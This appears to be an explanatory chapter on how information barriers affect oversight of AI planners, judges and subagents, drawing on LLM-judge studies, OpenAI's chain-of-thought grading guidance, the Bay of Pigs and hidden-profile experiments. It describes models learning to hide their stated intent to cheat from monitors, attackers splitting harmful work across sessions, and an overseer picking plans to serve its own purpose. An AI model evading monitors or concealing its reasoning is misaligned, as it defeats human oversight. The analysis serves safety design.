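### Judges that read the producer's reasoning

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind for simpler tasks. Language models judged whether answers to questions were correct, once seeing only the answers and once also seeing the reasoning that had produced them. The table covers 500 factual questions answered by a small model, Qwen3-8B, which got only 23.2% right. The figures are percentages of all 500 answers.

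| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only → with reasoning | Right answers rejected: answer only → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2 → 65.8 | 3.6 → 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 23.4 → 22.0 | 2.6 → 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.6 → 18.0 | 2.0 → 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.0 → 5.8 | 2.2 → 10.2 |

Qwen3-8B, which was judging answers from the same model, accepted many more wrong answers when it could see the reasoning behind them. The other weak judges also accepted more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the reasoning to find mistakes, and its overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. But it also rejected far more of the right answers, perhaps because correct answers sometimes came with bad reasoning.

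Even the strong judges did not reliably benefit from seeing the reasoning. On questions that required several facts, seeing it reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy from 78.6% to 76.8%, because the extra right answers it rejected outnumbered the extra wrong ones it caught. When DeepSeek-V3.1 produced the answers and reasoning, every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers, apparently because better reasoning was more persuasive even when it was wrong.

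School mathematics gave a misleadingly good result. Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6%, but it was then accepting 99.0% of the answers. Because 94.0% of the answers were right, a judge that accepted all of them would have done almost as well. Weak judges still accepted far too many answers on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.

Tu and colleagues also altered the reasoning to find out what the judges were responding to. Inserting true but irrelevant facts made nearly all the judges more likely to reject an answer, and inserting false facts had a stronger effect. The judges were therefore responding both to how smoothly the reasoning read and to whether it was true.

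These judges are older than the best current models, and stronger judges may use reasoning better. The reasoning in the experiment was the producer's own working, and an argument that a planner writes to win approval could be even more persuasive.

### Reference answers and source labels

A reference answer is an answer somebody has already established as correct. Showing a judge the reference answer is usually safer than showing it the producer's argument, because the reference answer comes from a party with no stake in the verdict. It also gives the judge something to compare the work with.

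Judges without a reference answer tend to rate generously. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 models on 5,000 prompts and responses. The models' ratings varied from run to run and clustered near the top of the scale, because most responses looked good in isolation.

References can also make up for a lack of expertise. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers checked an AI judge's verdicts on legal answers. They were not legal specialists, but they had the official answer and the relevant documents for each question, and they agreed closely with each other. In 10.8% of cases, the AI judge rejected an answer the researchers thought correct, and in 0.9% it accepted one they thought wrong. Some of the answers it rejected were consistent with the facts but not specific enough by its standard.

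An incomplete reference causes a different error. If the official answer lists two acceptable ways to back up a database, a judge may reject a third that works just as well. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging several judges cannot correct this, because they all use the same incomplete reference. A shared reference therefore gives each judge more information but can also make their errors less independent. The hospital could reduce this risk by telling its critic that the reference is one of several acceptable answers, and by having staff check rejections of unusual plans.

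Labels that identify the producer are harder to justify, because a label alone raised scores in the story experiment. Removing the label will not remove all favouritism, since *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites work linking judges' preference for their own output to how familiar the text is. Still, a planner's identity is relevant to the review if that planner often gets time zones wrong. The hospital could get most of the benefit of disclosing it by telling the critic to check time zones in every plan, or by revealing the planner's identity only after the critic has recorded its verdict.

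### Graders that do not see the reasoning

Hiding a model's reasoning from an evaluator can serve a purpose other than preventing bias. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, sets out early guidelines for reinforcement learning. In this training, a grader, often another language model, scores a model's attempts at tasks, and high-scoring behaviour is made more likely. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts.

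The aim is to keep a model's reasoning useful to a separate monitor that looks for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to catch when it writes down its plan to cheat. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour.

Suppose a model cheats on 10 of 100 training tasks and states its intention to cheat in its reasoning on eight of them. A grader that reads the reasoning gives those eight low scores. Training might then make the model stop cheating, or only stop mentioning it, since either change would raise its score. In both cases, a monitor reading the reasoning would find no stated intentions to cheat, so their absence would no longer be good evidence that the cheating had stopped.

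The barrier therefore protects the evidence rather than the grader. Reading the reasoning might well help the grader score more accurately today, and without it the grader will reward some cheating. The developer accepts this loss to keep the reasoning informative. The nurses' near-miss reports need the same protection, since people outside the safety team could also make good use of them in the short run.

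OpenAI had a policy against grading the chain of thought before it published these guidelines, but it sometimes did so by accident. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that a new automated system found such grading in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. An outside assessment, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with the analysis.

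The lack of clear damage does not show that the barrier is unnecessary. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make reasoning less informative, and the accidents were not tests of how much pressure that would take.

Pressure can also affect a model's reasoning indirectly. If developers repeatedly discard versions of a model that a monitor has caught and keep the rest, they may end up selecting models that reveal less, even though no grader reads the reasoning.

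The barrier also cannot preserve monitorability by itself. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied monitorability indirectly, by measuring how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Better base models and some design changes improved the ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

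For the hospital, this reason to hide the planner's working applies only if the critic's verdicts affect how the planner behaves later. If the hospital fine-tunes its next planner on the plans that passed, a critic that reads the working could train that planner to leave out its doubts. This can't happen if the hospital uses a fixed model for one migration.

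## Judging a whole plan when each role sees a part

The hospital's critic can read all ten steps, even without the planner's reasoning. Other barriers divide the plan itself. They put at risk the second half of premise 5, which requires that someone can judge the whole plan. An organisation can lose this ability even if everyone judges their own part perfectly.

Suppose the hospital requires only one employee to approve a payment of up to $10,000. A dishonest manager who wants to pay a friend's company $36,000 splits the bill into four payments of $9,000 and sends each to a different approver. All four approve, and none of them sees the total.

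More careful approvers would not help. On another day, four unrelated suppliers might each send a genuine bill for $9,000. If those bills look like the fraudulent ones, each approver sees the same thing on both days, so any rule that made her refuse a fraudulent bill would also make her refuse a genuine one. Lowering the limit to $2,500 would only force the manager to send 15 bills instead of four, and it would delay every honest payment above the new limit.

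### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 about 1,500 Cuban exiles, trained by the CIA, landed at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, and his forces soon defeated them. Kirkpatrick (1961), the CIA's Inspector General, reviewed the operation in *Survey Report by CIA Inspector General Kirkpatrick, October 1961*. The operation began in 1960 as a slow, secret build-up of guerrillas inside Cuba, but became an open invasion against an army of 32,000 and a militia of 200,000. The planners hoped the landing would shock Cubans into an uprising.

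Different people held the facts that counted against this plan:

| Who | What they knew | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| The CIA's analysts | Castro's hold on Cuba was growing stronger | Most did not know about the invasion |
| The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces | How landings from the sea work | A written copy of the final plan |
| The invasion's planners | The plan and the intelligence reports | Enough distance from the plan to judge it objectively |
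| President Kennedy | The political risks | Possibly, a clear warning that the landing needed control of the air |

The Joint Chiefs later said they had received the final plan only orally, so their staffs could not examine it in the normal way. They had assumed that the exiles could escape to the hills and fight as guerrillas if the battle went badly. Escape was more plausible at the original landing site, which was close to mountains. The planners had moved the landing to an area with a suitable airfield, but it was poor guerrilla country, and a surrounded force would have little chance of breaking out.

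The CIA kept most of its analysts out of the planning for the Bay of Pigs landing to protect secrecy. Amory (1966), who ran the agency's analytical side, recalls in *Robert Amory, Jr. Oral History Interview* that it traditionally left operations to a separate directorate, on the principle that the fewer people who knew, the better. Richard Bissell, who headed that directorate, borrowed a few of Amory's staff and swore them to secrecy, but some of them told Amory anyway. Amory was the duty officer the day before the landing, and he asked the CIA's director what to do if anything came up. The director told him that he had nothing to do with it, so Amory read the cables from Uruguay, Nigeria and elsewhere, then went home and played tennis.

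Bissell even used the analysts' own estimate that Castro's position was getting stronger to argue to the President that the invasion had to happen now or not at all. The same estimate was a reason to doubt that Cubans would rise up, but most of the analysts could not point this out because they didn't know that anyone was counting on an uprising.

Further barriers divided the project itself. For security reasons, the head of its regular intelligence section never had access to the war room or clearance for aerial photographs. Instead, four officers in the section preparing the invasion interpreted the intelligence. Kirkpatrick thought a disinterested specialist should have done this. He also criticised the CIA for never asking capable people outside the operation for "a cold and objective appraisal". The barriers continued to keep reviewers out long after they had stopped protecting the secret.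 American newspapers had been reporting on the exiles' recruitment and training for more than three months, often with some accuracy.

Kirkpatrick's conclusions were controversial inside the agency. Bissell answered them point by point, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Pfeiffer (2016) also strongly disputed them in *Bay of Pigs Volume V*, a draft history that the CIA never finished. The CIA's chief historians found serious faults in that draft, including its polemical tone.

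Secrecy also seems to have been only part of the problem. According to the History News Network, Bissell's own aides told him in 1960 that the goal of overthrowing Castro was "unachievable", and nothing suggests that he told Kennedy. Amory denied that the CIA had deceived the President about the risks, and blamed senior officials outside the CIA for not speaking up. Letting the analysts in would therefore have helped only if they had objected and someone with authority had listened.

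The CIA changed its practice under its next director, John McCone. Amory says that no large operation then went ahead until the analysts had commented on it. They could ask how many supporters the agency really had in a country and estimate whether those people could bring down the government. The reform let a few more people know each secret so that they could judge the whole plan.

### Facts that only one person knows

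People in the same room may still fail to combine what they know. In 1985 the psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced a type of experiment called a hidden profile. Every member of a group receives some shared facts, which favour a wrong answer, and some facts that nobody else has. The group can find the right answer by combining the facts that were not shared.

*Consilience* (2026), a paper on communication between AI agents, summarises a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod of experiments in which some facts were given to only one member of a group. These groups discussed the facts everyone had substantially more than the facts only one member had, and they found the right answer significantly less often than groups whose members all had every fact.

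Much of this pattern can arise even if nobody is biased or secretive. Suppose each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, independently of the others. A fact that all four know then has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact that only one of them knows. If the right answer depends on four facts of the second kind, one from each person, the chance that all four come up is less than 1% (0.3⁴ = 0.0081).

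### Hidden profiles for language models

For *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 hidden-profile tasks for groups of AI agents. In one, four agents must choose between a hill, a town beyond a tunnel and a city across a bridge. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails up the hill, and that the other two places have shelter or supplies. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the group should take the driveway up the hill.

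The researchers also tested people on three of the tasks. People got 12.5% of answers right before discussion and 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% when everyone had all the facts from the start. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents went from 0.8% to 23.3% after discussion, compared with 73.3% when they had all the facts.

Across all 65 tasks and 15 models, groups with the facts divided among their members averaged 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in groups, at 67.1%, but that was 31 points below its score with all the facts. Models that were larger or reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups.

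These figures show how badly a group can do, but they don't measure how often real groups fail. Every task was designed so that the shared facts point to the wrong answer, which may be uncommon in ordinary work. GPT-4.1 also wrote most of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those that it usually failed when given just one agent's facts. Current models are more capable than the ones tested, but individual ability was only weakly linked to group performance, so they may still have this problem.

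To find out where the groups failed, Li and colleagues changed how agents communicated on 18 of the tasks:

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| A separate agent summarised each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of sharing one or two facts and an objection, then a summary and a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent stated everything it knew at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

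The last row shows that the agents could combine the facts once they had them. They failed mainly to bring the facts into the conversation. Weaker groups often agreed on an answer before the private facts came up, while better ones noticed that some information was new to them and asked for more. The summaries helped GPT-4.1 much less than the full statements did, probably because a summary can include only what somebody has already said.

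The gains may look larger on these tasks than they would elsewhere. In ordinary discussion, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 17.3% on these tasks but 55.0% on the full set.

Several simpler remedies were disappointing. GPT-4.1 agents told to share everything reached 46.7% accuracy on the three original tasks, well short of the 73.3% they achieved with all the facts. Longer discussion helped up to 15 rounds, but accuracy fell at 20. Instructing one of four agents to disagree raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Discussion also helped larger groups less, adding 35 percentage points in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven, although the researchers used only a few tasks for each of the largest sizes.

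### Relays and subagents

A designer can divide a task over time as well as between people. Ought, a research organisation, ran experiments in which people took turns on the same problem, each with only a few minutes and little context. Language models work in a similar way when a task is too long for one context window and a new run has to continue from notes.

Passing on context takes time. Suppose each person in a relay has ten minutes, and spends six reading the notes and one updating them. That leaves three minutes for the problem, so a task that would take one person an hour needs a relay of twenty people. Shorter notes would leave more time for the work but make it easier to lose an important discovery. People may also keep improving the next small step without anyone having time to ask whether the whole approach is wrong.

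AI developers disagree about how much context subagents should share. Some favour giving each one the full history of the task, because earlier actions reflect decisions that nobody has written down. Suppose one of the hospital's subagents changes how the new database stores patient numbers, while another writes a program that expects the old format. Both can do their jobs correctly and the system still won't work. Others prefer isolated subagents with short, focused instructions. Anthropic's advice to send large reading tasks to subagents supports this approach, since filling a model's context can make it perform worse.

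The better choice depends partly on how closely the subtasks are connected. Three subagents can read three manuals separately, because what one finds does not change what the others should read. But subagents writing parts of the same program need to know one another's decisions. Sharing everything would solve that problem, but it would also show the critic all the planner's reasons for rejecting the safer method.

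### When an attacker divides the work

The dishonest manager split his bill because he knew each approver would see only one part. Attackers can do the same to AI models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign whose operators divided the work into tasks that each looked innocent on their own.

Separate contexts help an attacker who splits a harmful plan across several requests. A designer may value a new session because it excludes the planner's excuses, but it also excludes the suspicious request made an hour earlier. Training the model to examine each request more carefully has the same limit as asking the approvers to be more careful. If an attacker's request looks exactly like an honest engineer's, the model cannot refuse the first without refusing the second.

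The company running the model can look for patterns across sessions, but then it has to keep records of what customers do and let a person or a program inspect them. An attacker may also spread the work over several accounts or several companies' models, so even one company's complete records might contain only part of the plan.

### What each remedy gives back

Every way of restoring whole-plan judgement passes some information back across the barrier, so a designer has to decide how much to give up.

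A cumulative record gives up relatively little of the separation between approvers. The hospital's payment software could add up everything approved for each supplier and refuse any payment that takes the total above $10,000. The second payment would fail because it would bring the total to $18,000. The approvers would not need to see one another's decisions, but whoever received the refusal could infer that somebody else had already paid this supplier. The record also works only if the software adds up the right payments. If the friend's company uses four names, the software must count them as one supplier.

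A running total works for risks that can be counted, such as money spent or records copied. It helps much less when a plan is dangerous because of how different kinds of steps combine. The hospital could not tell from a running total that one executor is making a temporary copy of the patients' records while another opens the server to outside contractors.

Structured summaries can reveal such combinations. Each executor could report which data it handled, who can now access that data and what it assumed about the other steps. The first executor would report a copy on the server and the second would report outside access to the server, so someone reading both reports could see the danger. The hospital would have to decide in advance which questions to ask, and whoever judges the plan would not consider anything the form left out.

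In the hill example from Li and colleagues' experiment, each agent had just one private fact, so two rounds of sharing one or two facts could easily reveal all the group's private information. The experiment therefore supports a disciplined exchange of information, but it provides little evidence about whether a group can recover most of the benefit while its members keep some information private.

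The hospital could instead let one role see everything. In the same study, single agents with all the facts did far better than groups, and a bank's risk managers can see both sides of the Chinese wall for a similar reason. This option gives up the most protection. If the overseer leaks, every secret leaks at once, and its instructions can reveal information to roles that were not supposed to have it. An AI overseer also has to read more than any other role, so it may overlook a detail that a specialist would have noticed.

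However, the overseer can sometimes judge a plan without seeing everything. To notice the danger to the patients' records, it has to know what each executor will do, but not why the planner chose those steps. A hospital that uses a barrier only to prevent bias can therefore show its critic all ten steps and still hide the planner's argument. The conflict with premise 5 is much harder to avoid when the steps themselves are secret, as they were in the Bay of Pigs operation.

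Finally, people can choose among written plans, as in Drexler's open agency model. They then have a document to examine, which the Joint Chiefs did not. But a plan can change after people approve it. On the evening before the exiles landed, Kennedy cancelled the next morning's air strikes unless there were overriding reasons to keep them. The operation's military chief had urged Bissell to insist that cancelling them would be disastrous. The Secretary of State offered to let Bissell and a colleague telephone the President, but they declined, and the Secretary concluded that the strikes were not vital. Kirkpatrick partly blamed the lack of a formal written plan that stressed how much depended on the strikes.

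The hospital could guard against a similar mistake by writing down which steps depend on one another. If step seven is safe only because step three makes a backup, the whole plan should go back for approval whenever step three changes. With this record, the people who carry out step seven would learn something about step three that a strict barrier might have withheld.

### The objection to separated AI services

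A more fundamental objection to Drexler's approach is that dividing AI into separate services either makes it useless or leaves the main safety problem unsolved. If no part can understand the whole task, the system may not be able to do anything important. If one part understands it well enough to produce powerful plans, that part could be dangerous by itself, and surrounding it with other roles does not make it safe.

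Drexler replies that his approach does not depend on keeping the parts weak. He writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and that an arbitrarily capable model could fill any role. He expects safety to come from the relationships between the roles. The planner cannot carry out its own plan, the executors have limited tasks and budgets, and the roles check one another under conditions that make collusion difficult. He also argues that a large project such as building a factory already needs separate planning, management and auditing, so merging them into one opaque process would not simplify the work much.

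This answers the objection that the parts must be too weak to matter, but it does not show that a highly capable part will be safe. The checks help only if the systems doing them don't cooperate with that part or share its flaws. Some supporters of related designs accept that separation works around the problem of building an AI that people could trust indefinitely. They see it as a compromise while nobody knows how to solve that problem.

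The objection applies most strongly to an AI overseer that judges the whole plan, because it must understand everything. A designer can limit the overseer's power by letting it select plans but not write or execute them. Approving or rejecting a single plan is a choice between two outcomes, which gives the overseer one bit of influence. Picking one plan from 1,000 gives it about ten bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10), which could be enough to find the one plan that serves a purpose of its own. Drexler leaves the final choice to people, but if a plan is too long for them to read, they will have to rely on an AI system's summary.
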